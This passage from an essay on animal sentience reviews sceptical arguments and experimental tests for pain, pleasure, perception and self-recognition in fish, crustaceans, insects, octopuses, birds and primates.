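Joseph LeDoux applies this argument to fear, since he thinks the defensive survival circuit works without conscious fear in people too. Someone who meets a snake may freeze or leap back before feeling afraid. LeDoux regards what people say as the best evidence of what they feel and dismisses inferences about other species as "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates".

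Daniel Povinelli and Cecilia Heyes reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Povinelli and Steve Giambrone argued in 2000 that even closely related species can behave alike for different reasons. Humans might have kept behaviour they share with chimpanzees and added a new way of understanding it. If so, de Waal's inference from similar behaviour to similar minds would fail even for our nearest relatives. Marian Stamp Dawkins, an animal welfare scientist, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental because nobody can explain how any brain produces experience, and she wrote in 2012 that "the explanatory gap is as wide as ever".

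Sceptics usually argue that the evidence is poor, not that animals feel nothing. Some also worry that false analogies could mislead the search for treatments for patients. If a rat's freezing is not anxiety, a drug that stops the freezing may do nothing for anxious people, and a laboratory that calls the rat "anxious" could waste years on it.

LeDoux is right that freezing is weak evidence of felt fear. It may still be some evidence, since people who leap back from a snake usually feel afraid a moment later, and rats might too. His argument also depends on knowing which human reactions happen without awareness. The experiments used to identify those reactions can also show what people can do only when they are aware, and Birch based his proposed markers on this kind of evidence. Doubts about freezing are therefore a reason to look for better markers, but only a weak reason to give up on finding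 them.

Requiring speech would be harder to defend, because we could not then say whether a baby is in pain, and because people's reports about their own minds can be wrong, as they were for the students who rated Oliver. William James's argument from the match between pain and injury counts against the view that feelings do nothing, but it does not refute LeDoux, who needs only the narrower claim that this reaction does not require a feeling.

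Povinelli is right that two species can do the same thing by different means, but the claim that they do is a hypothesis, and it needs a test that could show it to be false. Dawkins's gap exists for humans too, since we cannot explain how human brains produce experience, and we give people anaesthetics without that explanation.

### A working procedure

To explain why a dog tore up a cushion, we should first describe what it did without naming a motive. "Paced and whined, then chewed the cushion for four minutes, starting six minutes after the door closed" is a description, while "took revenge" is an explanation. Similarly, "carried the dead infant for three days" describes what a monkey did, and "grieved" explains it. Filming the dog helps, because otherwise the owner sees only the stuffing on the floor.

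Then we need to say what else could explain the behaviour, in enough detail that each explanation could turn out to be wrong. Here, the alternatives to revenge are boredom and panic at being alone. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition* argues that careful analysis of each side's claims will advance disputes about animal minds, and that general principles such as Morgan's canon will not.

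Panic, boredom and revenge could each explain a torn cushion, so the damage alone doesn't show which was the cause. A panicking dog should start tearing soon after the owner leaves, but stay calm if a familiar person is in the house. A bored dog should start later, and do less damage if it has something better to chew. A vengeful dog should do more damage on days when the owner has annoyed it, and perhaps prefer the owner's cushion to a guest's.

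To compare these predictions we need matched controls, in which the same dog spends the same length of time in the same room and only one thing changes, such as whether a sitter is there. Pfungst's blinders are a good model, because Hans wore them whether or not he could see the questioner.

People who score the videos should not know what happened before the owner left or which explanation the experimenter prefers. In *Paw-spective shift*, two assistants who did not know the research aims coded the students' written descriptions. People who handle the animal should not know these things either, where possible, or should stay out of its sight, because the errors in von Osten's trials came from the handler, not the scoring.

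It also helps to ask what the behaviour does for this species. When a chimpanzee bares its teeth in what looks like a smile, it is often signalling fear or submission. The question can also reveal needs that humans don't share. Hens clean their feathers by bathing in dust, and hens on a bare wire floor will go through the motions without any. People do nothing like it, so an observer who looked only for human signs of frustration could easily miss this one.

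## Testing for pain

In people, pain usually starts with nociceptors, nerve endings that fire only when something damages tissue or nearly does. Their signals enter the spinal cord, where they can trigger a reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove before other signals reach the brain and the person feels pain.

Limbs can pull away even with no brain attached. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe severed octopus arms that withdrew quickly from forceps, fresh water and acetic acid but not from gentle touch or seawater. The arms stopped responding when experimenters cut the nerve cord inside them. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) describe old experiments on frogs and dogs with severed spines. When experimenters hurt a limb that had lost its connection to the brain, the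 animal's legs even moved roughly towards the injured place.

An animal that pulls away from a pinch may well be in pain, but a reflex would probably make it pull away even if it felt nothing. A useful test has to measure a response that a reflex could not easily produce. Many experimenters inject a small amount of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, which stings people and makes mice writhe, and then watch what the animal does.

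### Tending the wound

*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes a 2003 experiment in which Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout. They injected other trout with salt water, and handled some without injecting them. All the fish breathed faster and stopped eating, but both effects lasted longer after acid or venom. Trout injected with acid or venom also rocked from side to side on their fins, and those injected with acid rubbed their lips on the gravel and the tank walls.

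The salt water injections make it unlikely that the needle alone caused the rubbing. A reflex might speed up breathing, but it is harder to see how one would make a fish rub its lip on the gravel. But the injured trout swam about and used their shelter as much as usual, which is a little odd if they were in serious pain.

Atlantic cod reacted in almost the opposite way to trout. In *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod*, fish injected with the stronger of two acid solutions spent less time under shelter, but they breathed no faster than fish injected with salt water. Fast breathing is therefore a poor general sign of pain in fish.

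Early experiments on pain in crustaceans gave conflicting results. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes a 2008 experiment in which Stuart Barr and his colleagues treated one antenna of each glass prawn with acetic acid or caustic soda. The prawns groomed that antenna and rubbed it against the tank. Other researchers then brushed hydrochloric acid or caustic soda on the antennae of three decapod species, saw no increase in such behaviour, and concluded that these chemicals did not affect decapods.

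In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) reported another test, which they ran in 2008. They injected water or acid into one hind leg of each of 96 shore crabs and watched the crabs for five minutes. The table shows how many of the 24 crabs in each group showed each behaviour.

| Injection | Rubbed the leg | Held the leg up | Shed the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
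| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% acid | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5% acid | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| 1% acid | 8 | 10 | 20 |

Stronger acid did not produce more rubbing, probably because many crabs cast off the leg before they could rub it. The difference between acid and water is hard to dismiss, but Barr worked on both the prawn and crab studies, so the result would be more convincing if an independent laboratory repeated it.

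Until recently, people often cited the absence of wound tending in insects as evidence that insects feel no pain. Gibbons and her colleagues tested for wound tending in 82 bumblebees. They touched one antenna with a soldering iron, either heated to 65 °C or unheated, or left the bee alone. Over the next two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other for 0.75. For bees touched with the unheated iron, the averages were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance.

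Over the full 25 minutes, heat made no detectable difference to how long the bees groomed the touched antenna. The result depends on the first two minutes, the only period in which the effect remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gibbons and her colleagues suggest that nociception stopped around then. This is plausible, because they had chosen a temperature that does bees no lasting harm, but if so, the experiment is evidence of brief pain at most.

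Gibbons and her colleagues argue that the brain must take part when a bee grooms a burnt antenna, because the antenna's nerves run directly into it. This rules out a purely local reflex, like a spinal frog moving its leg. It doesn't show whether the bee feels anything, since brains do a great deal unconsciously.

The absence of wound tending is also hard to interpret. Schnell and colleagues describe algae octopuses that held a crushed arm in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five had wrapped other arms around the injury. Injured squid don't tend their wounds, even when they can reach them. They become more sensitive to touch all over, including on the uninjured side. Perhaps a squid gets no useful information about where it is hurt but is still in a bad state.

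People also become oversensitive after an injury. On sunburnt skin, a shirt can hurt (allodynia) and a slap hurts more than usual (hyperalgesia). *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, published in November 2026, reports both in the black garden ant. Researchers had previously studied such lasting states in only one insect, the fruit fly. Oversensitivity makes it less likely that an animal's response is a fixed reflex, but changes in the nerves could cause oversensitivity without any feeling.

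### Painkillers, and drugs that only look like painkillers

If an injured animal stops rubbing its wound after being given a painkiller, pain may have caused the rubbing. But a local anaesthetic such as lidocaine blocks signals from the nerves near the wound, so it should also stop a reflex. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, which used groups of six animals, lidocaine reduced the grooming that followed an acid injection. This supports the idea that signals from the wound cause the grooming, but a cuttlefish that felt nothing might have responded in the same way.

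Morphine is more interesting because in mammals it acts mainly on the brain and spinal cord. It reduced the rocking and rubbing in trout. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, describe a similar result in adult zebrafish. After an injection of acid into the belly, the fish writhed, circled near the surface, turned darker and produced more of the stress hormone cortisol. Morphine prevented all of these changes, but not when its action was blocked with naloxone.

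However, a drug can also stop a behaviour by making an animal too drowsy or weak to perform it. In one species of crab, morphine reduced the response to electric shocks, and naloxone reversed the effect. But morphine also made the crabs respond less to a moving shadow, which does not hurt, so the weaker response to shocks may not have been due to pain relief.

Another experiment tried to separate the two explanations by offering shore crabs a dark shelter from bright light and shocking some of them inside it. If morphine relieved pain, drugged crabs should have kept using the shelter despite the shocks. In the early trials, however, drugged crabs did not use it whether or not they had been shocked. The drug had changed how responsive or mobile they were, and there was no sign that it had made the shocks hurt less.

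Barr and Elwood's experiment on crabs supports the same conclusion. Half of the crabs received morphine before the injection into the leg. The drug clearly affected them, since 20 of those 48 crabs made threatening displays, compared with two of the 48 given water. Yet it did not reduce rubbing, holding up the leg or shedding it. Morphine may not relieve pain in crabs, so this result is only weak evidence that they feel none. But the apparent morphine effect no longer counts as evidence that crabs feel pain.

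In the prawns, the local anaesthetic benzocaine reduced grooming and rubbing after the chemicals, but it did not reduce rubbing after a pinch.

Researchers can avoid mistaking sedation for pain relief by choosing an injury that makes the animal less active. Sinmez and colleagues describe zebrafish larvae that swam less in dilute acid, unless they had first been in a bath of aspirin, lidocaine or morphine. A sedative should have made them swim even less. Opioids can make horses run about, so the drugs could have stimulated the larvae instead, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three did so by just enough to offset the acid's effect.

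### Trading harm against reward

A simple reflex should not depend much on what an animal would lose by responding. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel used this idea to test hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. They gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reports that it took a higher voltage to make crabs leave a shell they liked, or leave when they could smell a predator. For 24 hours after a shock, crabs were also more willing to investigate and choose another shell.

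In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave 41 bumblebee foragers from eight colonies a choice of four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each pair was marked with a different colour. The bees first fed with all four feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the pair that always held 40% sugar to 55 °C.

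When all the feeders held 40% sugar, heating reduced the hot pair's share of feeding visits from 50% to 30%. When the other feeders held less sugar, bees put up with the heat more often. They also seemed to decide before they felt or tasted anything. Landings without feeding were less than half as frequent on their last trip as on their first, which suggests they had learned which colours or places to go to. In a follow-up with only ten bees, Gibbons and her colleagues left all the feeders empty, and the bees still chose in the same pattern.

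The result is suggestive but not strong. In the key comparison, the quality of the alternatives made more difference once the good feeders were hot, but if heat had no such effect, a result at least this extreme would still turn up by chance about 4% of the time. Every bee also met the unheated feeders first, so practice could have changed its choices. Brown and Birch warn that nobody has directly or extensively replicated some of the findings on trade-offs.

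The physiologist Michel Cabanac thought that such findings, if they hold up, are evidence of feeling. He found that thirsty rats' drinking changed smoothly with both the sweetness of the liquid and the temperature they had to endure to get it. He argued that animals compare different things by how good or bad each one feels, much as shoppers compare apples and shoes by price.

But some animals balance costs and benefits without comparing anything. Certain parasitic wasps seem to leave a patch of caterpillars according to a fixed rule about how many they have met. The nematode *C. elegans* is a harder case, because it does appear to weigh costs against benefits. It will cross a harmful barrier when hungry, and is more likely to cross if the food smells stronger or the barrier is weaker. Brown and Birch explain that the mechanism can be very simple. In some cases two sensory neurons, one for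 the smell and one for the barrier, send signals to a third, and the stronger signal determines what the worm does.

They conclude that researchers should look at how an animal makes the trade-off. Bees remember which colour goes with heat, and hermit crabs take account of a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, whereas the worm seems to respond only to the chemicals touching it. The distinction is sensible, but it shows only that bees and crabs process more information than worms. As far as Brown and Birch know, nobody has checked whether people can make such trade-offs unconsciously.

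Cabanac's account also has a problem, because pain often makes people worse at weighing options. It distracts them from simple tasks, such as telling high tones from low ones, and makes them value immediate rewards over later ones. Brown and Birch suggest an experiment based on this. If present pain takes over attention more than remembered pain does, a bee standing on a hot feeder might demand more sugar than a bee choosing from memory. The opposite result would not prove that bees feel no pain, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

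### Staying away from the place

An animal that avoids the place where it was hurt yesterday is responding to a past injury rather than one happening now. In a place-avoidance test, researchers confine an animal in one of two distinctive chambers after an injury. Later they let it roam between the chambers and measure whether it spends less time in that one than before.

Robyn Crook published the best-known invertebrate version in 2021, using pygmy octopuses and chambers with spotted or striped walls. She recorded which chamber each octopus preferred, then injected some with acetic acid and shut each of these in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Hours later they avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with salt water kept their old preference. Each group had only seven or eight animals, but Schnell and colleagues still find the avoidance convincing. It is easier to accept because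 the octopuses were injected before they entered the chamber, so something about the injury must have lasted while they were inside.

Crustaceans make similar changes even when this means giving up protection. In *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, Elwood (2025) reviews experiments in which they left a dark shelter after being shocked inside it and avoided it afterwards. They were less likely to leave when they had more to lose by leaving. Crustaceans shocked outside a shelter used shelters more, so shocks do not simply make them restless.

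Avoidance learning is common in insects too. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* describes fruit flies that learned to avoid a smell after it was paired once with an electric shock and remembered it a day later. Cockroaches and honeybees learned to avoid places where they had received shocks.

This rules out a momentary reflex but not learning without feeling. Birch pointed out that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus. A brain could presumably do the same unconsciously. In flies, *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (2025) links both the quick escape and the lasting avoidance to nerve pathways that carry signals up from the body. Such work could eventually reveal whether a fly's avoidance takes much more than the worm's three neurons.

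Experiments on rodents suggest that avoidance reflects the unpleasantness of pain more closely than flinching does. According to *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents avoid a chamber where they were injected with formalin or acetic acid. The painkiller clonidine prevented this avoidance at doses that did not reduce their immediate reactions to the injury. Similarly, a patient on morphine may still notice pain but mind it less. Clonidine might also have disturbed the rodents' memory, so a careful experimenter would check that they could still learn about something harmless.

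An animal's failure to avoid a place where it may have been hurt is ambiguous too. Calves castrated with several kinds of pain control did not avoid the pen where it happened. The pain control may have worked, or the procedure may have failed to teach the calves to associate the pen with pain, so Sinmez and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the calves felt none.

### Choosing relief

The most persuasive sign that an injury hurts would be that an animal seeks out a painkiller only when it is injured. To test this as well, Crook injected octopuses with acid and kept them for a period in the chamber they preferred, then gave them lidocaine at the same site and put them in the chamber they had originally liked less. They later preferred that second chamber. Octopuses given salt water instead of acid before the lidocaine did not change their preference.

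This second group matters because some drugs are pleasant even when nothing hurts. A healthy rat may return to a place where it was given morphine because it enjoyed it. Lidocaine injected into an octopus's arm was evidently not pleasant in itself.

But Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment lacked another control, a group of octopuses injected with acid and then with salt water instead of lidocaine. Without that group, we can't rule out that the octopuses preferred the second chamber only because they were avoiding the first, where the acid had affected them. The acid might also have been wearing off by the time they received lidocaine. So the experiment provides good evidence that octopuses learned to avoid something and weaker evidence that they valued relief.

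Crook also recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, after removing the brain. Acid caused more than 30 minutes of activity, and lidocaine quickly stopped it, which confirms that the drug blocked signals from the wound. Because the brain was absent, the recordings can't show what those signals would have felt like. Schnell and colleagues think that if an animal sought out a drug that acts in the brain, that would be better evidence that it wants a feeling to stop.

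Researchers have also tested which pain treatments calves prefer. After disbudding, the removal of a calf's horn buds, calves learned to associate some pens with local anaesthetic alone and others with local anaesthetic plus a longer-lasting painkiller. When the painkiller was meloxicam, they spent more time in the pen they associated with it, as expected, but when it was ketoprofen, they spent less. The experimenters suggested that the ketoprofen had worn off towards the end of the session, so the calves remembered the pain coming back. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

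Tests for pain have so far had no clear success in insects. In 2017 Julia Groening and two colleagues offered honeybees plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine. Bees missing part of a leg drank more of both than uninjured bees did, but they did not show a stronger preference for the morphine. Neither did bees with a clip on one leg. We would expect this result if bees feel no lasting pain, but also if morphine does nothing for bees or if they could not learn which drink brought relief. A better test would first find a drug that reduces a bee's reaction to injury without slowing the bee down, and then offer bees that drug.

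### Does pain need a cortex?

Brian Key, the neuroscientist who rejected Klein and Barron's case for insects, thinks that none of this behaviour can show that fish feel pain. He argued in 2016 from the structure of their brains:

1. Across the vertebrates, similar structures do similar jobs. Both fish and people process smells in olfactory bulbs, for example.
2. In people, the structure responsible for felt pain is the cortex, which can do this because of its layers, its columns of cells and the rich connections within and between its regions.
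3. Fish have no structure with these features.

So, Key concluded, fish do not feel pain.

The third premise is largely right, but the step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak. Even if every human pain needs a cortex, another animal might produce pain in another way. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it is common in biology; bats, for example, fly without the feathers that birds use.

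Key can answer that anyone can watch a bat fly, whereas whether fish feel pain is still in question. He would be right that multiple realisation establishes only a possibility. But his argument works only if that possibility is remote, and we cannot judge how remote it is from human brains alone.

Birds weaken Key's argument but don't refute it. Sinmez and colleagues describe work that traced nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls and found repeated, column-like circuits with two-way connections, although the overall arrangement differs from that of a mammal's neocortex. If Key required a neocortex in the strict sense, he would have to exclude birds as well as fish. But he could instead require only the columns and two-way connections, which would exclude fish but not birds.

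Accounts based on the midbrain are a more direct challenge, because fish have a midbrain. If Merker is right that the midbrain can support consciousness by itself, a fish's lack of a cortex matters much less. In 2016 Barron and Klein also argued that the midbrain gives vertebrates basic experience by combining certain kinds of information, and that a bee's brain combines the same kinds.

*Emotional pain in non-human mammals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the 1980s in which electrical stimulation deep in the brain produced full distress calls, even in mammals without a neocortex. But an animal could make these calls without feeling anything, just as a severed octopus arm can recoil without feeling. Damage to the cortex can also reduce such calls. Isolated infant macaques normally called more than 20 times a minute, while those with damage to the anterior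 cingulate cortex called fewer than ten times. Mota-Rojas and colleagues think the cortex may only adjust a feeling that starts lower in the brain. Someone who agrees with Key could reply that the feeling itself had faded.

Removing parts of the octopus brain has not shown which part produces pain either. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which blinded octopuses learned by touch to accept an object that came with food and reject one that came with a shock. After surgeons removed the upper part of the brain, the octopuses kept accepting the object that came with a shock. But that part contains the main learning and memory centres, so the octopuses might still have felt the shocks but failed to learn from them.

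Key's argument is a reason to be less confident that fish feel pain than that monkeys do. Treating it as decisive would be a mistake, because then no behavior in trout, octopuses or bees could ever count as evidence of pain.

### Pleasure and play

Researchers have studied pain far more than pleasure, partly because pain is easier to cause and to recognise. This focus on pain gives a one-sided picture of sentience, and it harms the animals studied. Of the 72 shore crabs that Barr and Elwood injected with acid, 42 lost a leg.

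In his interview with Scientific American, Jeff Sebo suggests several signs of joy to look for instead. Rats make sounds too high-pitched for people to hear when they play or are tickled. These sounds are reasonable evidence of pleasure because rats are mammals and the setting is playful. By themselves, they would be much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a distress call is. The magazine's introduction to the interview also mentions turtles that "dance" when they expect food, but this could be mere arousal, which may be pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

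Optimism is easier to test. Researchers teach an animal that one signal means something good and another means something bad, then give it one halfway between them. People in a good mood tend to expect the better outcome, so an animal that approaches the halfway signal quickly may be in a good mood too.

Researchers have given zebrafish a test of this kind. The fish learned that one arm of a maze led to food and that a net would chase them in another, and were then given access to an arm between the two. At four months old, fish with a genetic defect that affects ageing entered this middle arm more slowly than normal fish. Both groups responded alike to the two familiar arms, so the slower fish were probably not just weak or confused. But separate groups tested at nine months showed no such difference, and a low expectation of food does not necessarily involve any feeling.

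Play may be the best evidence of pleasure in insects. Lars Chittka's laboratory in London, which also ran the hot-feeder experiments, published a study in 2022 of bumblebees that rolled balls for no apparent reward. In one experiment, 45 bees could walk straight to their food or turn aside to small wooden balls, and one bee rolled balls 117 times. In another, 42 different bees could move between two coloured chambers, only one of which had balls. After the researchers removed the balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber where the balls had been.

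This is the reward version of Crook's place-avoidance test, and the result makes it more likely that the bees found rolling balls rewarding. An unconscious learning signal could have produced the same preference, so the result does not settle whether the reward felt good.

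## Testing perception, self-recognition and memory

Researchers use pain tests to look for feelings that an animal would want to avoid. They use other experiments to study what animals notice, remember and work out. Some people use the results of these other experiments to judge whether an animal has experiences at all, while others assume that it does and want to know what kind of life it leads.

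If a crow consciously sees a grey square, it has experiences, but that tells us almost nothing about what it enjoys or fears. A jay's memory of where it hid a worm five days ago tells us something about how it lives, but the jay might have that memory without feeling anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers are unlikely ever to agree on a single scale from less to more conscious, and a profile of each animal along several dimensions is more realistic.

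### Blindsight in monkeys

Animals can't say what they see, so researchers look for tasks that people do differently when they consciously see something, and then give animals the same tasks.

Blindsight suggested a way to test whether animals are conscious of what they see. The patient DB could correctly guess where an object was while insisting that he saw nothing. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys whose primary visual cortex was damaged on one side. The monkeys could locate a light in the affected half of their visual field when they had to choose between places, but when they could also signal that there was no light, they acted as if they hadn't seen it.

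In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015), Yoshida and Isa found several faults with that experiment. For example, the monkeys signalled "no light" by pressing a large square that was on the screen only in the second task. Monkeys with this damage tend to look first at anything conspicuous on their good side, so the square might have attracted them.

Yoshida and Isa removed the left primary visual cortex of two Japanese macaques, which damaged their vision on the right. They then gave the monkeys two tasks in the same session, using the same spots of light. In the location task, a spot always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey earned a reward by looking at it. In the detection task, a spot appeared on only 30% of trials, and on the rest the monkey had to keep looking at the centre of the screen.

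If a monkey sees the spot on 87.6% of trials and guesses between the two places on the rest, it will be right 93.8% of the time in the location task. In the detection task, it should find the spot on about 87.6% of the trials that have one. Yoshida and Isa compared predictions like this with what the monkeys did.

| Spot and monkey | Location task | Predicted detection | Actual detection |
|---|---|---|---|
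| Damaged side, monkey T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Damaged side, monkey A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Good side, very dim spot, monkey T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Good side, very dim spot, monkey A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Yoshida and Isa used the dim spots to test whether any weak signal would produce the same gap. The dim spots didn't produce it, so the damage seems to have done more than make the monkeys' vision fainter. Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a spot appeared, which changed how willing the monkeys were to act as if they had seen one. The gap remained after they accounted for this.

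However, a monkey that keeps its eyes on the centre is choosing a response to try to earn juice, not reporting its experience. The human patient G.Y. tended to say "no" when asked whether he saw something, but this tendency disappeared when experimenters told him to guess if unsure. The monkeys' task was closer to guessing.

The comparison is still evidence that monkeys normally have visual experience. The same injury leaves both monkeys and people able to locate things they fail to detect, and in people it also takes away the visual experience. A sceptic can reply that the monkeys lost only a brain signal used for detection, and the experiment does not rule this out.

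Research on the same two monkeys also casts doubt on some popular markers of consciousness. The monkeys could remember where an "unseen" spot had been for up to two seconds. In *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (2017), an arrow that was correct 80% of the time helped both monkeys look at such spots faster. If monkeys can remember and attend to things they don't consciously see, then short-term memory or attention in a fish is weaker evidence of consciousness than it might seem.

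### A cue that helps only when it is visible

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to compare conscious and unconscious vision without surgery. The researchers asked 36 people to find a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star first appeared on one side, and the reward was always on the other.

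People who could see the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. In other trials the star appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, and people said they had not seen it. In these trials they chose the correct chest less than half the time, so the hidden star must have drawn them towards the wrong one.

Rhesus macaques did the same. They learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but when it appeared only briefly they were right on just 43.5% of trials and did not improve over hundreds of attempts. Random guessing would almost never produce a score that low over that many trials.

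Another version of the task measured how quickly the subjects looked at a target opposite the star. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that the study compared four macaques with 145 people. Compared with uninformative stars, a star that lasted 250 milliseconds made both species respond faster, while a very brief star made them respond more slowly.

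A weaker signal usually has a weaker effect, not the opposite one, so the reversal needs an explanation. Ben-Haim and colleagues think that the monkeys, like the people, perceived the long star consciously and the brief one unconsciously. But a brain without conscious experience could produce the same result if it had a reflex that turns attention towards any flash and a learning system that needs a clear signal. A brief star would then trigger only the reflex, while a long star would let the animal learn to overrule it.

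Ben-Haim and colleagues tested how much signal strength mattered in people by telling some participants about the hidden stars partway through the experiment. Many of them then began to see the stars, and did nearly as well as people who had been shown the stars for longer. The stars were no brighter and were shown for no longer than before, so awareness seems to have made the difference. Researchers can't repeat this test with monkeys because they can't tell them about the stars.

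Crump and Birch think it is reasonable to assume that what holds for people in this case also holds for macaques, because the two species have similar brains. But those similarities already made it very plausible that macaques are conscious, and an argument from similar brains would not work for a bee.

The psychologist Robert Hampton (*Animal consciousness*, 2021) accepts that the experiment reveals another striking similarity between monkeys and people, but thinks it should not persuade anyone who was undecided. He wants a theory of what consciousness does that explains why a monkey would need it for this task. People can learn the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, so it would be odd if they needed consciousness "simply to look away from a star".

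Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, goes further and calls the argument circular. Only people's reports connect the pattern with awareness, so the argument has to assume that animals that respond like people also feel like people, which is the point in question. "Circular" seems too strong, because we also rely on an analogy with ourselves when we decide that a friend is in pain. A better objection is that an unfeeling animal with the reflex and the learning system would probably produce the same results, so the results should hardly change our minds about whether an animal feels.

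Crump and Birch suggest a more demanding version. Researchers would show the star for gradually longer periods until performance suddenly changed, say at 50 milliseconds. They would then check whether the same threshold appeared in different tasks, such as reversal learning or connecting sights with sounds. This adds a measurable threshold to Birch's earlier masking proposal. A shared threshold in bees would be much harder to explain as a reflex. But someone who thinks a brain can broadcast information widely without feeling could accept the result and still deny that bees have experiences.

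### What a crow's neurons do before it answers

The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and two colleagues looked for signs of experience in the brains of two carrion crows. They trained the crows to report whether a grey square had appeared on a screen, and made some squares so faint that the crows noticed them only about half the time.

A crow that had seen a square had to move its head if a red signal followed, but keep still if the signal was blue. If it had seen nothing, the rule was reversed. The signal came after a delay of 2.5 seconds, and until then the crow could not know whether it would have to move. Any brain activity during the delay that matched its answer was therefore not just preparation for a movement.

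The researchers recorded from single neurons in a region that functions in birds much as the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. Güntürkün (2021) reports in *The conscious crow* that 262 of the neurons responded to the task. Some fired as soon as the square appeared, and their activity depended on its brightness. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity matched what the crow would later report, even when the crow reported a square that had not been there.

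The published study, *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), calls this pattern an "empirical marker of avian consciousness". In monkeys and people, activity linked to conscious sight also comes slightly later than activity that reflects the strength of the stimulus. In *Consciousness without cortex* (2021), Nieder concludes that an animal does not need a mammal's layered cortex to be conscious. Güntürkün is more cautious because the sensory areas of birds' brains have cortex-like circuits. The recordings came from a region without these circuits, but that region receives information from areas that have them.

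Gutfreund objects that the neurons' activity may only have reflected a decision. If a crow gives different answers to identical squares, something in its brain must differ between the two cases, whether or not the crow experiences anything. Neuroscientists have found similar activity in other species without calling it consciousness. He notes that Nieder and his colleagues accept that they don't know whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

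The false alarms fit either view. A crow that reported a square when there was none might have had the experience of seeing one, as people sometimes think they feel a phone vibrate, or it might have guessed. Letting the crows bet on their answers could help distinguish the two, since a crow should bet less when it is guessing.

The recordings do weaken the argument that animals without a neocortex cannot have experiences, because one of the patterns that scientists associate with experience occurs without one. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, an overview published in 2025, adds that the evidence from birds so far fits three leading theories of consciousness, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

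### The mirror mark test

An animal can see a square without having any idea of itself. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup published a test meant to show whether an animal has such an idea. He gave chimpanzees a mirror and let them get used to it. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee. Later they made odd, repeated movements in front of the mirror, as if to check whether the reflection copied them, and then used the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see.

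Gallup then anaesthetised the chimpanzees and painted red dye on their faces where they could not see it directly. When they woke, he first watched them without the mirror to check whether they could feel the dye. After he returned the mirror, they touched the marks much more often. Two marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror did not inspect their marks during 30 minutes in front of one, so it seems chimpanzees first have to learn what a mirror does.

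De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, thinks a mark test is hardly necessary for apes. When he wears sunglasses, chimpanzees use them as mirrors to look inside their mouths and feel their teeth. He has worked with monkeys for years and never seen one do this.

Even among chimpanzees, only about 40% of the 97 tested have passed the mirror test. About 65% of human infants pass by the age of 18 months. Of three Asian elephants tested at the Bronx Zoo, only Happy passed. Patty was one of the two that failed, and hardly anyone would conclude that her life matters less.

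### The fish that scraped its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections but had stopped by the seventh day. In the meantime, the fish did strange things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down.

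Kohda and colleagues then injected a brown mark, about one millimetre by two, under the skin of eight fish. Four had it on the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. A wrasse has no hands, but many fish scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None did so before the injection, with a transparent mark, or with the brown mark while a sheet covered the mirror.

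The journal published the study after both positive and negative reviews, together with de Waal's essay. He gave three reasons for doubt:

- Scraping is a standard reaction in many fish, whereas chimpanzees and dolphins do new and varied things in front of mirrors.
- The wrasse might have thought that it was seeing another fish with a parasite.
- The injection might have irritated the skin, so that the fish felt the mark as well as seeing it.

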